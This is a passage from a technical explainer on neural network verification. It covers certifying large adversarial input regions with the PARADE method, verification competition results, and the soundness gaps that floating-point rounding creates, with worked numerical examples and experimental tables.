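In the diamond example, the remaining inputs satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1/2. Suppose the verifier splits the box [−0.2, 1] × [−0.2, 1] at x₁ = 0.4. In the left half, x₁ is at most 0.4, so x₂ must be at least 0.1, and the verifier can discard the quarter of that half where x₂ is below 0.1. This box contains a real counterexample at (1, 1), so splitting cannot certify it, but the trimming works the same way on boxes that can be certified.

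A more computationally intensive version uses the same inequalities to narrow l and u for individual hidden units. On a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, it reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million. The running time fell much less, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each subproblem took longer. On another benchmark, with networks for databases and video streaming, it halved the number of subproblems but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, while the less intensive trimming reduced it to 1,166. The extra computation was clearly worthwhile for a controller of a simulated quadrotor drone. The verifier completed that proof in about 22 hours, using 1.1 billion subproblems, whereas it had not finished after three days without trimming.

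A search for a large region checks many similar boxes, so reusing work from one check in the next would help. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, tried this with the exact check written as a mixed-integer program. When the new box lies inside the old one, the solver's earlier search tree and bounds remain valid, but when the box grows, the solver may have to reopen closed cases. Reusing earlier work reduced the running time in most cases and solved some problems that had exceeded the time limit when the solver started from scratch. They used an open-source solver that nobody has compared with the best ones on this task, so the benefit for leading verifiers is unknown.

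### The scale of current verifiers

Researchers compare verifiers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Most of its image problems concern safe boxes, but verifiers do the same computation for adversarial boxes.

α,β-CROWN finished first in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). It won again in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026). The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

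The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. Its results show roughly how much the relaxation can verify on its own.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 54 |
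| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 418 | 161 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 100 seconds | 121 | 120 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 0 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, which ran without a graphics processor. The designers of the benchmark with 100 classes also removed every case that plain CROWN could prove. Even so, branching adds almost no proofs on the malware networks but more than doubles the number on the collision-avoidance networks.

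When researchers first checked the properties of the collision-avoidance networks, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within the time limit of about two minutes per problem.

A network's number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the network with 138 million parameters, but some of these allow changes to only a single pixel. It completed 123 of 200 proofs for two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, although each colour value could change by only 1/255. It settled 38 of 60 problems from convolutional networks trained to be easy to certify, but the designers chose these problems partly for their difficulty.

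One benchmark builds networks from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, using much the same construction as the hardness proof. Four tools settled all 100 of these networks within about 100 seconds each. Random formulas of this size are easy for modern SAT solvers, so this doesn't conflict with the hardness result.

### Tests with known answers

For most competition problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If a tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a valid counterexample, the organisers accept the proof. For instance, the tool ACT received full points for proving all 200 vision-transformer properties. That benchmark's designers had already removed most cases with known counterexamples, so they warn that it may not expose false proofs.

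Troxell and colleagues addressed this by building 225 problems, 203 of which satisfy the property by construction. For the other 22, which use polynomial networks, the evidence was a numerical search that found no violation. They gave five verifiers 600 seconds per problem on ordinary processors. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 193 problems, NeuralSAT in 188, PyRAT in 160, Marabou in 122 and nnenum in 105. The last three scored lower partly because they couldn't handle some types of network. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 36 of the 46 networks built from paired units.

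In 31 of the problems, the size of the box is set relative to the exact radius at which the property fails. α,β-CROWN proved only 19 of these and NeuralSAT 27. When the box reached 99.9% of the exact radius, several verifiers reported counterexamples that don't exist, mostly because of their numerical tolerances. A search for the largest adversarial box ends with the same kind of borderline check, because that box normally touches the edge of the adversarial set.

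A false counterexample only makes the certified region smaller than necessary, but a false proof invalidates the guarantee. Troxell and colleagues separately tested boxes extending slightly beyond the exact radius and found a bug that made one popular verifier report false proofs. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

### Proofs about networks that run on real computers

Even a bug-free verifier proves properties of the network as computed in exact real arithmetic. The deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that the difference can be large enough that the proof does not hold for the deployed network.

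The order of operations alone can change the result of a floating-point sum. In double-precision arithmetic that rounds down, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because it can't store 2^53 + 1. If it subtracts first, the result is 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. An attacker can build such a sum into a network as a switch that makes the network behave one way in exact arithmetic and another way on a particular machine. Szász and colleagues built networks with such hidden switches, and all the verifiers they tested failed to bound the deployed outputs correctly.

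Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the deployed network would still round. The deployed network may therefore correctly classify some inputs in a region that the verifier has certified as adversarial. Rounding differences are usually tiny in an ordinary network, so requiring a margin of at least a small δ should prevent most such errors, but the margin can't protect against a network built to exploit those differences.

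The 2026 competition dealt with a related problem by running every reported counterexample through one fixed version of the software that executes the networks. The input had to satisfy the problem's constraints exactly. If the output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample couldn't overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible, but that the results still depend on the software.

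Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should treat the deployment environment as part of the problem, including its number format and the orders in which it may add numbers, though they expect this to be considerably harder to compute. They also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a fixed number of digits after the point. Its rounding errors have a known limit, so a verifier could include them in its bounds and prove statements about the deployed network.

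## Shrinking a box until it can be certified

PARADE starts with a box that is too large and uses each failed proof to decide how to shrink it. Its checks are inexact because its verifier relies on linear bounds, and it isn't guaranteed to find the best box. In return, it calls the verifier only once per box.

A more direct method treats the sides of the box as variables and follows the gradient of the certified bound. Liu and colleagues use it for safe boxes. At every step they recompute the bounds of all hidden units, differentiate them with respect to the half-widths, and penalise any shortfall in the certified lead. If the final box still fails, they repeatedly multiply all the half-widths by 0.99 until it passes. They acknowledge that recomputing the bounds so often is slow.

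PARADE avoids this by keeping the linear function L fixed while it chooses the next box, which makes the choice an easy optimisation problem. The verifier's bounds don't have to be differentiable either, so PARADE can also use DeepG, a verifier for geometric changes such as rotation.

### Fitting the first box

PARADE first runs attacks around the original input and collects the adversarial inputs they find for one target class. It then takes the smallest box that contains them all, so each coordinate runs from the lowest to the highest value among those inputs. Dimitrov and colleagues call this box O, for overapproximation. For pixel changes, they used 2,500 adversarial images from each of two gradient-based attacks. For geometric changes, they tried 15,000 random settings of three parameters or 50,000 of four.

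O usually contains many correctly classified inputs. Dimitrov points out that, despite its name, O can also leave out part of the adversarial set, because the attacks may not find all of it. Every later box lies inside O, so PARADE never recovers the missing part.

In the diamond example, attacks starting from the original input (1, 1) might mostly find the near side of the diamond. Suppose they return points close to (1, 0), (0, 1), (−0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.2). Then O is about [−0.2, 1] × [−0.2, 1]. The largest adversarial box, [−0.5, 0.5] × [−0.5, 0.5], doesn't fit inside O. The best adversarial box inside O is [−0.2, 0.5] × [−0.2, 0.5], with area 0.49 instead of 1.

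### One round of shrinking

PARADE calls the current box U, starts with U = O, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the verifier on U to get L and its lowest value e on U. If the target class has several competitors, keep the L with the lowest minimum.
2. If e is at least 0, return U.
3. Otherwise set p = −c·e, where c is a chosen number from 0 up to 1. If p is no larger than a small threshold t, set p = 0.
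4. Find the largest box inside U on which L is at least −p, and make it the new U.

If no box passes within a fixed number of rounds, PARADE reports a failure.

Since L(x) = a·x + b is lowest at a corner of the box, the condition in step 4 is a single linear inequality in the lower ends l and upper ends u of the new box:

Σ aⱼlⱼ (over positive aⱼ) + Σ aⱼuⱼ (over negative aⱼ) + b ≥ −p.

Only one end of each interval appears in it. If aⱼ is positive, raising the lower end helps, and if aⱼ is negative, lowering the upper end helps. The other end can stay where it is.

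The number p determines how much the step cuts off. With p = −e, the inequality already holds on U, so the box stays the same. With p = 0, L is never negative on the new box. Since L lies below the margin everywhere in U, this already proves the new box adversarial when there are two classes. A negative p would only make the box smaller than necessary.

Setting p = 0 can shrink the box far too much, because L comes from the old box, where the relaxation is looser. On the first box in the diamond example, L is positive only where x₁ + x₂ is below 1/2, although the true margin in the upper right quadrant is positive up to x₁ + x₂ = 1. Setting p = 0 would shrink O to [−0.2, 0.25] × [−0.2, 0.25], with area 0.2025, where the lowest true margin is still 1/2. A positive p keeps some inputs where L is negative, because the verifier will compute a tighter L for the smaller box and may then be able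 to certify them.

### The diamond, round by round

Take c = 0.5 and t = 0.01, and let "largest" in step 4 mean the greatest area. In the first round e is −1, so p is 0.5 and the inequality becomes u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1.25. The lower ends stay at −0.2, so the area is (u₁ + 0.2)(u₂ + 0.2), which is greatest when both upper ends are 0.625.

| Round | Upper end of both intervals | L(x) | e | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
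| 1 | 1 | 0.333 − 0.667(x₁ + x₂) | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.394 − 0.515(x₁ + x₂) | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.504 | 0.427 − 0.432(x₁ + x₂) | −0.007 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.495 | 0.430 − 0.425(x₁ + x₂) | 0.010 | box certified |

In round 3, c times the shortfall is about 0.004, which is below the threshold, so PARADE sets p to 0. The final box has sides of about 0.695 and an area of about 0.483. The best adversarial box inside O has area 0.49 and the best overall has area 1, so the starting box accounts for nearly all of the lost area.

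Most of the small remaining loss comes from the threshold. With a much smaller t, round 3 would have used p = 0.004 and produced a certified box of area 0.489. But PARADE needs a threshold, because e might otherwise never reach 0. If U lies within one linear piece and there are two classes, L equals the margin, so each round multiplies e by exactly c.

Other values of c give these results for the same O and t:

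| c | Verifier calls | Final area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 0.48 |

A larger c makes each cut smaller, so PARADE needs more verifier calls but usually ends with a larger box. In this tiny network the bounds tighten so quickly that raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 gains nothing, but deeper networks benefit more. Dimitrov and colleagues varied c on a convolutional network with scaled and shifted digits. Raising c from 0.45 to 0.85 increased the number of regions PARADE found from 25 to 44, out of a possible 46, while the average run grew from 1.6 rounds and 264 seconds to 10.6 rounds and 871 seconds.

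### When the first box is too large

A larger O leaves out less of the adversarial set, but it can make L useless. Suppose the attacks on the diamond had found all four of its corners, so that O was [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The upper lines for max(0, x₁) and max(0, −x₁) are then (x₁ + 1)/2 and (1 − x₁)/2, which add up to 1. The corresponding lines for x₂ also add up to 1, so L is −1 everywhere. No box inside O satisfies L ≥ −0.5, so PARADE fails in the first round, even though O contains the largest adversarial box.

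Moving all the sides inward by the same amount and rerunning the verifier each time would solve this particular problem. On the box [−r, r] × [−r, r], L is 1 − 2r everywhere, so the verifier accepts the box once r falls to 1/2. The box with r = 1/2 is the largest adversarial box.

Dimitrov and colleagues used equal shrinking to deal with a related failure. On two networks for handwritten digits, e started below −1,000 and PARADE did not converge. They moved all the sides inward equally until e was above −100, then let PARADE continue from there. They suspect the bounds had accumulated too much error because these networks were so deep and wide.

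Equal shrinking is usually a poor method on its own, because it moves sides that could have stayed in place. Starting from [−0.2, 1] × [−0.2, 1], it ends at [0.3, 0.5] × [0.3, 0.5], with an area of only 0.04.

### Pixel changes: maximising the total width

For changes in pixel brightness, PARADE measures the size of a box in step 4 by its total width. It solves

maximise Σⱼ (uⱼ − lⱼ)

subject to the inequality above, with the new box inside the old one. The objective and all the constraints are linear, so a standard solver finds the exact optimum even for thousands of pixels.

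This linear program may narrow a few coordinates to zero width. It raises the lowest value of L from e to −p while losing as little total width as possible. Narrowing coordinate j at the end where L is lower raises this lowest value by |aⱼ| times the width removed. The solution therefore narrows the coordinate with the largest |aⱼ| first, to zero width if necessary, before moving on to the next largest. Unless some coefficients are tied, at most one coordinate ends up partly narrowed.

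For example, suppose U is the unit cube in three dimensions, the inequality is u₁ + 2u₂ + 3u₃ ≤ 3, and the lower ends of the box are all at 0. The box with the greatest total width has widths 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 2, but it has no volume. The box with the greatest volume has widths 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Its volume is 1/6, although its total width is only about 1.83.

A flattened box doesn't solve the formal problem of maximizing volume, but it can still contain an enormous number of digital images. If each of 784 pixels can take five brightness levels, fixing 10 of them divides the number of images by 5^10, or about 10 million. Removing one level from every pixel divides it by (5/4)^784, or about 10^76. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore accept boxes with a few fixed pixels, in which most of the others keep a wide range.

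Total width is still only a rough substitute for the number of images or the volume. In the first round on the diamond, both coefficients are equal, so the upper ends 1 and 0.25 give the same total width as 0.625 and 0.625. If the solver returns the first pair, the run ends with an area of about 0.42 instead of 0.48, although the final total widths are almost identical.

### Geometric changes: maximising the volume

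With geometric changes, the box has only three or four coordinates, such as the angle of rotation and the scaling factor. Flattening one of them would fix the rotation at a single angle, for example. PARADE therefore maximises the logarithm of the volume,

Σⱼ log(uⱼ − lⱼ),

subject to the same constraints. The logarithm falls without limit as a width approaches zero, so the best box never has a flat side.

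Dimitrov and colleagues solve this with projected gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves l and u a small step in the direction that increases the objective and then repairs any violated constraint. The repair first moves the new box back inside the old one. If L is still too low at the worst corner, the repair multiplies that corner's coordinates by a common factor chosen to bring L up to −p. In the first round on the diamond, the box's upper ends shrink from 1 and 0.8 to 0.694 and 0.556. Further steps even out the two widths.

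Scaling can push a side outside the old box, so the repair ends by moving the box back inside once more. This occasionally breaks the inequality again, but that is harmless because the verifier checks the next box.

For handwritten digits, Dimitrov and colleagues ran 200 steps of gradient ascent from each of 50 starting points and kept the best result. For small colour photographs, they ran 50 steps from each of 500 starting points. They used many starting points because they expected gradient ascent to stop at local optima. However, every local optimum of this problem is global, because the problem is a special case of the concave program that Behroozi uses to find the largest box in a polyhedron. The extra starting points can only compensate for the rough repair step and for runs that stop too early.

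An exact solution is fairly simple. Let wⱼ be the new width of coordinate j, Wⱼ its old width, and M the highest value of L on the old box. Since only one end of each interval has to move, the inequality becomes

Σⱼ |aⱼ|wⱼ ≤ M + p, with wⱼ ≤ Wⱼ.

*Exact Solution Procedure for the Log-Linear Continuous Knapsack Problem* (Lahiri, 2024) gives an algorithm for problems of this form, which arise in dividing a limited resource among several activities. The algorithm splits M + p equally among the n coordinates, so coordinate j gets the width (M + p)/(n|aⱼ|). If any of these widths is larger than the old one, the coordinate with the smallest |aⱼ|Wⱼ keeps its old width, and the algorithm splits the rest of M + p among the others in the same way.

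In the three-dimensional example, the budget is 3, so each coordinate gets 1, and the widths are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Lahiri's example has the same coefficients but a budget of 5. An equal share of 5/3 would make the first width larger than 1, so the first coordinate keeps its full width of 1. The other two then get 2 each, which gives widths of 1 and 2/3. The algorithm needs at most one pass per coordinate, so it would be fast enough for images. PARADE could therefore also maximise the log-volume of pixel boxes, without flattening any pixel, but the certified regions wouldn't necessarily be larger.

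Solving every round exactly doesn't guarantee the best final box, because each round picks the best box for the current L without accounting for how that box's shape affects the next L. Dimitrov and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is greedy.

The geometric experiments also split O before shrinking it, because DeepG is more precise on smaller boxes. PARADE shrinks each part separately, and the reported size is the sum of the parts' sizes. The shrunken parts may no longer touch, so this sum can be the total size of two separate adversarial regions instead of the size of one.

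### Soundness and convergence

Dimitrov and colleagues prove two theorems about PARADE. The soundness theorem guarantees that any box PARADE returns is provably adversarial. This holds because PARADE returns a box only in step 2, immediately after the verifier has found that e is at least 0 on that box. (If e is exactly 0, two classes could still tie at a corner.) A bad choice of c or a poor repair step can make the box smaller or cause PARADE to fail, but it can't make the result wrong. The theorem requires the verifier to be sound, and it gives no guarantee about the size of the box.

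The convergence theorem needs a stronger assumption, which Dimitrov and colleagues call objective-monotonicity. Let X be a box inside a larger box Y, and let L_X and L_Y be the functions that the verifier computes for them. The assumption is that

the lowest value of L_X on X ≥ the lowest value of L_Y on X.

In other words, recomputing the bound for the smaller box never makes it worse there. The new box in round i was chosen so that the old L is at least −p on it, and p was −c times the old e. If the assumption holds, the new e must therefore satisfy

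eᵢ ≥ c·eᵢ₋₁, and so eᵢ ≥ cⁱ·e₀.

The shortfall shrinks by at least a factor of c in every round. On the diamond it shrinks faster, from 1 to 0.25 to 0.007, because L also becomes tighter. Once p falls to the threshold, PARADE sets p to 0, and under the same assumption the next box passes.

This can be slow when c is close to 1. If e starts at −100 and the threshold is 0.01, the theorem's limit for c = 0.99 is about 900 rounds. In the pixel experiments, Dimitrov and colleagues started with c = 0.99 but multiplied c by 0.99 in every round, which lowers the limit to about 43 rounds.

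DeepPoly, the verifier used for pixel changes, doesn't always satisfy the assumption. The one-input network from the previous section, with margin 0.1 + max(0, x + 1/2) − max(0, x − 1/2), is a counterexample. On the interval from −1 to −0.1, the first unit's input ranges from −0.5 to 0.4. DeepPoly's rule picks the lower line y ≥ 0, so L is 0.1 and the interval passes. On the smaller interval from −0.8 to −0.1, the unit's input ranges from −0.3 to 0.4, and the rule switches to the line y ≥ x + 1/2. L is then x + 0.6, which falls to −0.2 at the left end, so DeepPoly rejects this interval even though it certifies the larger one.

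Dimitrov and colleagues report that the condition holds for most boxes in practice, though they give no figures. They argue that a verifier that often violated it would have very loose bounds on small boxes.

The assumption can also fail even with perfect bounds if the target class has several competitors. Suppose the target's lead over one competitor falls to −1 at one corner, and its lead over another to −0.9 at a different corner. Step 1 keeps only the first L, and with c = 0.5 the cut raises the lowest value of that L to −0.5. If the second corner is still in the box after the cut, e is −0.9 in the next round. For the same reason, p = 0 doesn't always produce a box that passes when there are more than two classes. PARADE then needs more rounds to deal with the competitors in turn.

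### From boxes to polyhedra

PARADE has an optional last stage that looks for a larger adversarial region with slanted sides. It starts with the whole of O and cuts pieces off, without cutting into the certified box U, until the verifier can certify the remaining polyhedron P.

The first kind of cut is based on the margin. For each competing class whose L is not yet positive throughout P, PARADE starts from the constraint L(x) ≥ 0. This constraint would usually remove part of U as well, so PARADE computes the lowest value of L on U. If that value is negative, PARADE uses it in place of 0, which shifts the cut outward so that it touches U but removes none of it.

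These cuts are often not enough. In the experiments, the bound improved a lot in the first few rounds and then hardly changed, because each round produced nearly the same cuts as the one before. The diamond shows how this can happen. The first L, shifted so that the cut removes none of the final box, gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.990. The remaining polygon still contains the point (1, −0.2), where the margin is −0.2. Both coordinates still range from −0.2 to 1, so the hidden units have the same ranges, and the verifier computes the same L and produces the same cut again.

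PARADE therefore adds cuts from every unstable hidden unit. The verifier has linear lower and upper bounds on the number each unit receives. Requiring the lower bound to be at least 0 would keep the unit on, and requiring the upper bound to be at most 0 would keep it off. No network input could strictly satisfy both requirements, but PARADE shifts both cuts until neither removes any part of U. The shifted cuts narrow the unit's range, which tightens the relaxation.

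On the diamond, these extra cuts remove too much. The hidden units receive x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂, so the shifted cuts are the sides of U, and P shrinks to the box PARADE already had.

The polyhedron does much better when the hidden units combine several inputs. For a network with the margin 1 − |x₁ + x₂| and the same starting box O, PARADE goes through the same four boxes as before and ends with an area of about 0.483. The only cut that removes anything is x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.990, and both the margin and the hidden units produce it. The verifier certifies the remaining polygon, which has an area of about 0.93, nearly twice that of PARADE's box. The whole adversarial part of O has an area of 0.94.

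The extra area requires more computation. On a box, a formula gives the lowest and highest values of a linear function, but on a polyhedron each value requires solving a linear program, so every unstable unit adds two programs per round. Dimitrov and colleagues reduce the work by solving them only for units that are unstable on O, since a unit that is stable on O is also stable on any region inside it.

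Dimitrov and colleagues used the polyhedral stage only for pixel changes. This stage requires a verifier that loses precision only at the hidden units, but DeepG already loses some before the network's first layer, when it encloses the transformed images. The exact size of the polyhedra is hard to compute, so the team bounded the number of images in P from below by counting those in U, and from above by counting those in a box around P.

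## How large the certified regions are and what they cost

Dimitrov and colleagues tested PARADE on the standard image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs with 3,072 colour values each). They took the first 100 test images from each, dropped those the network already misclassified, and ran everything on a machine with one 16-core processor.

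### Pixel changes

The pixel experiments used five networks with 1,610 to 62,464 neurons. Only the largest was adversarially trained to resist attacks. For each network, the researchers chose a maximum change ε at which attacks succeed only some of the time. Across the five networks, the attacks succeeded on 109 of 414 correctly classified images. Some images had several possible wrong classes to target, so PARADE looked for one region for each of 194 pairs of image and target class. A region counted as a success if it contained more than 1,000 distinct images.

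The baseline was uniform shrinking, which moves all sides of the starting box inward equally. The last three columns give the number of certified regions, the median number of images in a region, and the average time.

| Network | ε | Possible regions | Uniform shrinking | PARADE, box | PARADE, polyhedron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1,610 neurons | 0.045 | 53 | 41; 10^24; 272 s | 53; 10^121; 114 s | 53; under 10^191; 1,556 s |
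| Digits, 3,604 neurons | 0.12 | 32 | 31; 10^339; 171 s | 32; 10^494; 74 s | 32; under 10^561; 141 s |
| Digits, 48,064 neurons | 0.05 | 29 | 15; 10^9; 1,933 s | 28; 10^137; 880 s | 28; under 10^173; 5,636 s |
| Photographs, 4,852 neurons | 0.006 | 44 | 28; 10^360; 238 s | 44; 10^486; 113 s | 44; under 10^543; 264 s |
| Photographs, 62,464 neurons | 0.008 | 36 | 26; 10^380; 479 s | 36; 10^573; 404 s | 36; under 10^654; 610 s |

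PARADE's box version succeeded in 193 of the 194 cases, while uniform shrinking succeeded in 141. In PARADE's one failure, the starting box already held fewer than 1,000 images. PARADE was also faster on every network. Its larger boxes also produced stronger attacks on randomized smoothing. The centres of the uniformly shrunk boxes reached only 26% to 59% of the radius that PARADE's centres reached.

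The medians include failed cases. On the digit network with 48,064 neurons, uniform shrinking failed in 14 of 29 cases, so its median of 10^9 is the size of its smallest successful region.

The table gives only the number of images in a box around the polyhedron, so the gain from the polyhedral stage is hard to judge. In hundreds of dimensions, a shape with slanted sides can fill a tiny fraction of such a box, so the polyhedron may hold barely more images than PARADE's own box. The polyhedral version took 1.5 to 14 times as long, and on the digit network with 48,064 neurons it needed 94 minutes per region instead of 15.

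PARADE also does better than an earlier method from the same group. *Scalable Inference of Symbolic Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) cuts pieces off the starting box with planes fitted to sampled points. On a digit network of the same design, with 3,604 neurons and the same ε, its median region held between 10^258 and 10^441 images and took 399 seconds to compute. PARADE's median box holds more than 10^441 images and took 74 seconds. The two experiments used different processors and different sets of image-target pairs, so the comparison is rough.

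### The counts in proportion

Digital photographs normally have 256 levels per colour value, so a change of 0.008 is two levels up or down. Each colour value can then take five levels, unless it is already close to the minimum or maximum. The allowed changes produce about 5^3072, or 10^2147, images. A box with 10^573 images contains one in every 10^1574 of them.

Numbers like these are easier to compare as an average number of levels per colour value. For example, a box that allows an average of 1.54 levels for each of a photograph's 3,072 colour values contains 1.54^3072, or about 10^573, images. The table gives the medians in this form.

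| Network | Levels allowed | Uniform shrinking | PARADE, box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1,610 neurons | up to 23 | 1.07 | 1.43 |
| Digits, 3,604 neurons | up to 61 | 2.71 | 4.27 |
| Digits, 48,064 neurons | up to 25 | 1.03 | 1.50 |
| Photographs, 4,852 neurons | up to 3 | 1.31 | 1.44 |
| Photographs, 62,464 neurons | up to 5 | 1.33 | 1.54 |

On the largest network, PARADE's boxes contain 10^193 times as many images as the uniformly shrunk ones, but only about 16% more levels per colour value. The medians of 10^137 for digits and 10^573 for photographs are also almost the same per pixel value. The median for photographs is larger mainly because a photograph has about four times as many values.

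PARADE's linear program may fix some pixels completely, so the boxes can be uneven in ways that an average does not show. For example, a box that fixes 2,252 colour values and lets the other 820 take all five levels also contains about 10^573 images. Dimitrov and colleagues show one region of 10^284 images in which the network classifies a 5 as a 3. The pixels with the widest ranges in that region all lie in the strokes of the digit, while many background pixels near the edges have moderate ranges. The twelve pixel-change regions they picture for the four smaller networks are all larger than the median for their network.

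A certified region that covers a tiny share of the allowed changes could still cover a large share of the adversarial set. This is because the network classifies many of the allowed images correctly, though nobody knows how many.

### Comparison with a gradient method

The method of Liu and colleagues, which follows the gradient of the certified bound, is a stronger baseline than uniform shrinking because it can give each pixel a different width. Their code works only for fully connected networks, so Dimitrov and colleagues used it to train a new digit network with 8 hidden layers of 200 neurons. Both methods started from the same boxes and had about 200 seconds per region. PARADE certified a region in all 84 possible cases, with a median size of 10^184 images, or 1.72 levels per pixel. The adapted method of Liu and colleagues certified one in 76 cases, with a median size of 10^46 images,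 or 1.14 levels per pixel.

Comparing boxes by the number of images they contain favours PARADE. Liu and colleagues maximise volume, so their method keeps every width above zero, but a width much smaller than one brightness level usually adds no images. PARADE can fix such a pixel and widen the box in other pixels. If the researchers had compared volumes instead, a PARADE box with even one fixed pixel would have lost because its volume is zero.

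The two methods also use different relaxations. Liu and colleagues enclose each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, which takes less memory than CROWN's bounds and is easy to differentiate. The area between these lines is usually larger than the area between DeepPoly's, and never smaller. Liu and colleagues partly make up for this by also computing a simple interval bound for each layer and keeping the better of the two. Some of PARADE's advantage may therefore come from its verifier rather than from how it chooses boxes.

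### Geometric changes

For geometric changes, Dimitrov and colleagues used networks trained to be less sensitive to them. The baseline split the starting box into 16 to 40 parts and kept those that the verifier accepted without shrinking. PARADE split the box into only two parts and shrank each one. They chose the baseline's number of parts so that it took about as long as PARADE or longer.

| Network | Changes | Possible regions | Splitting only | PARADE | Images in the median region | PARADE's time |
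|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3,604 neurons | rotate, scale, shear | 54 | 10 | 51 | 10^96 to 10^195 | 774 s |
| | scale, shift | 56 | 5 | 51 | 10^71 to 10^160 | 521 s |
| | scale, rotate, brightness and contrast | 48 | 2 | 40 | 10^70 to 10^455 | 370 s |
| Digits, 48,064 neurons | rotate, scale, shear | 50 | 9 | 44 | 10^77 to 10^205 | 835 s |
| | scale, shift | 46 | 2 | 42 | 10^64 to 10^174 | 441 s |
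| | scale, rotate, brightness and contrast | 52 | 2 | 46 | 10^119 to 10^545 | 537 s |
| Photographs, 4,852 neurons | rotate, scale, shear | 29 | 1 | 29 | 10^599 to 10^1173 | 1,369 s |
| | scale, shift | 32 | 1 | 32 | 10^66 to 10^174 | 954 s |
| | scale, rotate, brightness and contrast | 25 | 1 | 21 | 10^513 to 10^2187 | 1,481 s |

PARADE found 356 of 392 possible regions, while the baseline found 33, so shrinking helps a lot. The geometric tests did not include uniform shrinking, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from PARADE's particular way of shrinking.

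The image counts are harder to interpret for geometric transformations than for pixel changes. The adversarial box has only three or four parameters, but the table counts the images in the polyhedron of pixel values that DeepG puts around all the transformed images. Most of the images in this polyhedron are not rotated or scaled versions of the original.

As the three parameters vary, each of the 3,072 colour values in a photograph crosses at most 255 boundaries between levels. If these boundaries were flat, they would cut the parameter space into at most about 10^17 cells, each corresponding to a single digital image. The real boundaries are curved, so this limit is only approximate, but the number of genuinely transformed photographs must be vastly smaller than 10^599. A looser enclosure would increase the reported count, as long as the verifier could still certify it. The share of the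 allowed parameter range that each region covers would be a more useful measure.

The sizes also depend on c, the number that controls how cautiously PARADE shrinks the box. Dimitrov and colleagues varied c for scaled and shifted digits on the network with 48,064 neurons.

| c | Regions found, out of 46 | Images in the median region | Average rounds | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 25 | 10^59 to 10^167 | 1.6 | 264 s |
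| 0.55 | 36 | 10^52 to 10^162 | 2.9 | 333 s |
| 0.65 | 42 | 10^64 to 10^174 | 4.5 | 441 s |
| 0.75 | 44 | 10^67 to 10^181 | 6.7 | 585 s |
| 0.85 | 44 | 10^113 to 10^199 | 10.6 | 871 s |

The median falls slightly between 0.45 and 0.55, probably because PARADE finds 11 more regions and these tend to be small. Most of the geometric experiments used c = 0.65 as a compromise. In this test, raising c from 0.65 to 0.85 roughly doubled the time but made the lower limit on the median size 10^49 times as high. The sizes in the larger table are therefore not the best that PARADE can do.

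### Distance from the largest region

PARADE clearly finds larger regions than the methods it was compared with, but it is unknown how close they are to the largest ones. The size of each certified region is only a lower bound on the size of the largest. Showing that a region is nearly optimal would also require an upper bound, a size that no adversarial region can exceed. Dimitrov and colleagues didn't compute one, and the starting box doesn't provide one because the attacks may have missed part of the adversarial set.

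Two experiments from 2020 suggest the gap varies a great deal. In the first, Dimitrov and colleagues tested three fully connected networks with one digit, one target class and one ε. On a network with two layers of 50 neurons, a single cut was enough, and the certified region held about 10^285 images, the same order of magnitude as the starting box. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons, the method made 71 cuts in 105 minutes. The starting box held 10^334 images, but the largest box the researchers found inside the final region held only 10^88. The experiment can't show how many of the missing images are correctly classified, how many are adversarial but can't be certified with the relaxation, and how many are adversarial but don't fit into the inner box.

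The second experiment compared verifiers on a network trained on mortgage records. It varied only two inputs, so the researchers could compute areas exactly. With DeepPoly, the median certified area was 7.3 and the average time was 105 seconds. The tighter triangle relaxation more than doubled the median area, to 16.5, but took 396 seconds on average. PARADE used DeepPoly for all its pixel experiments, so its boxes may also be smaller than a tighter relaxation could certify.

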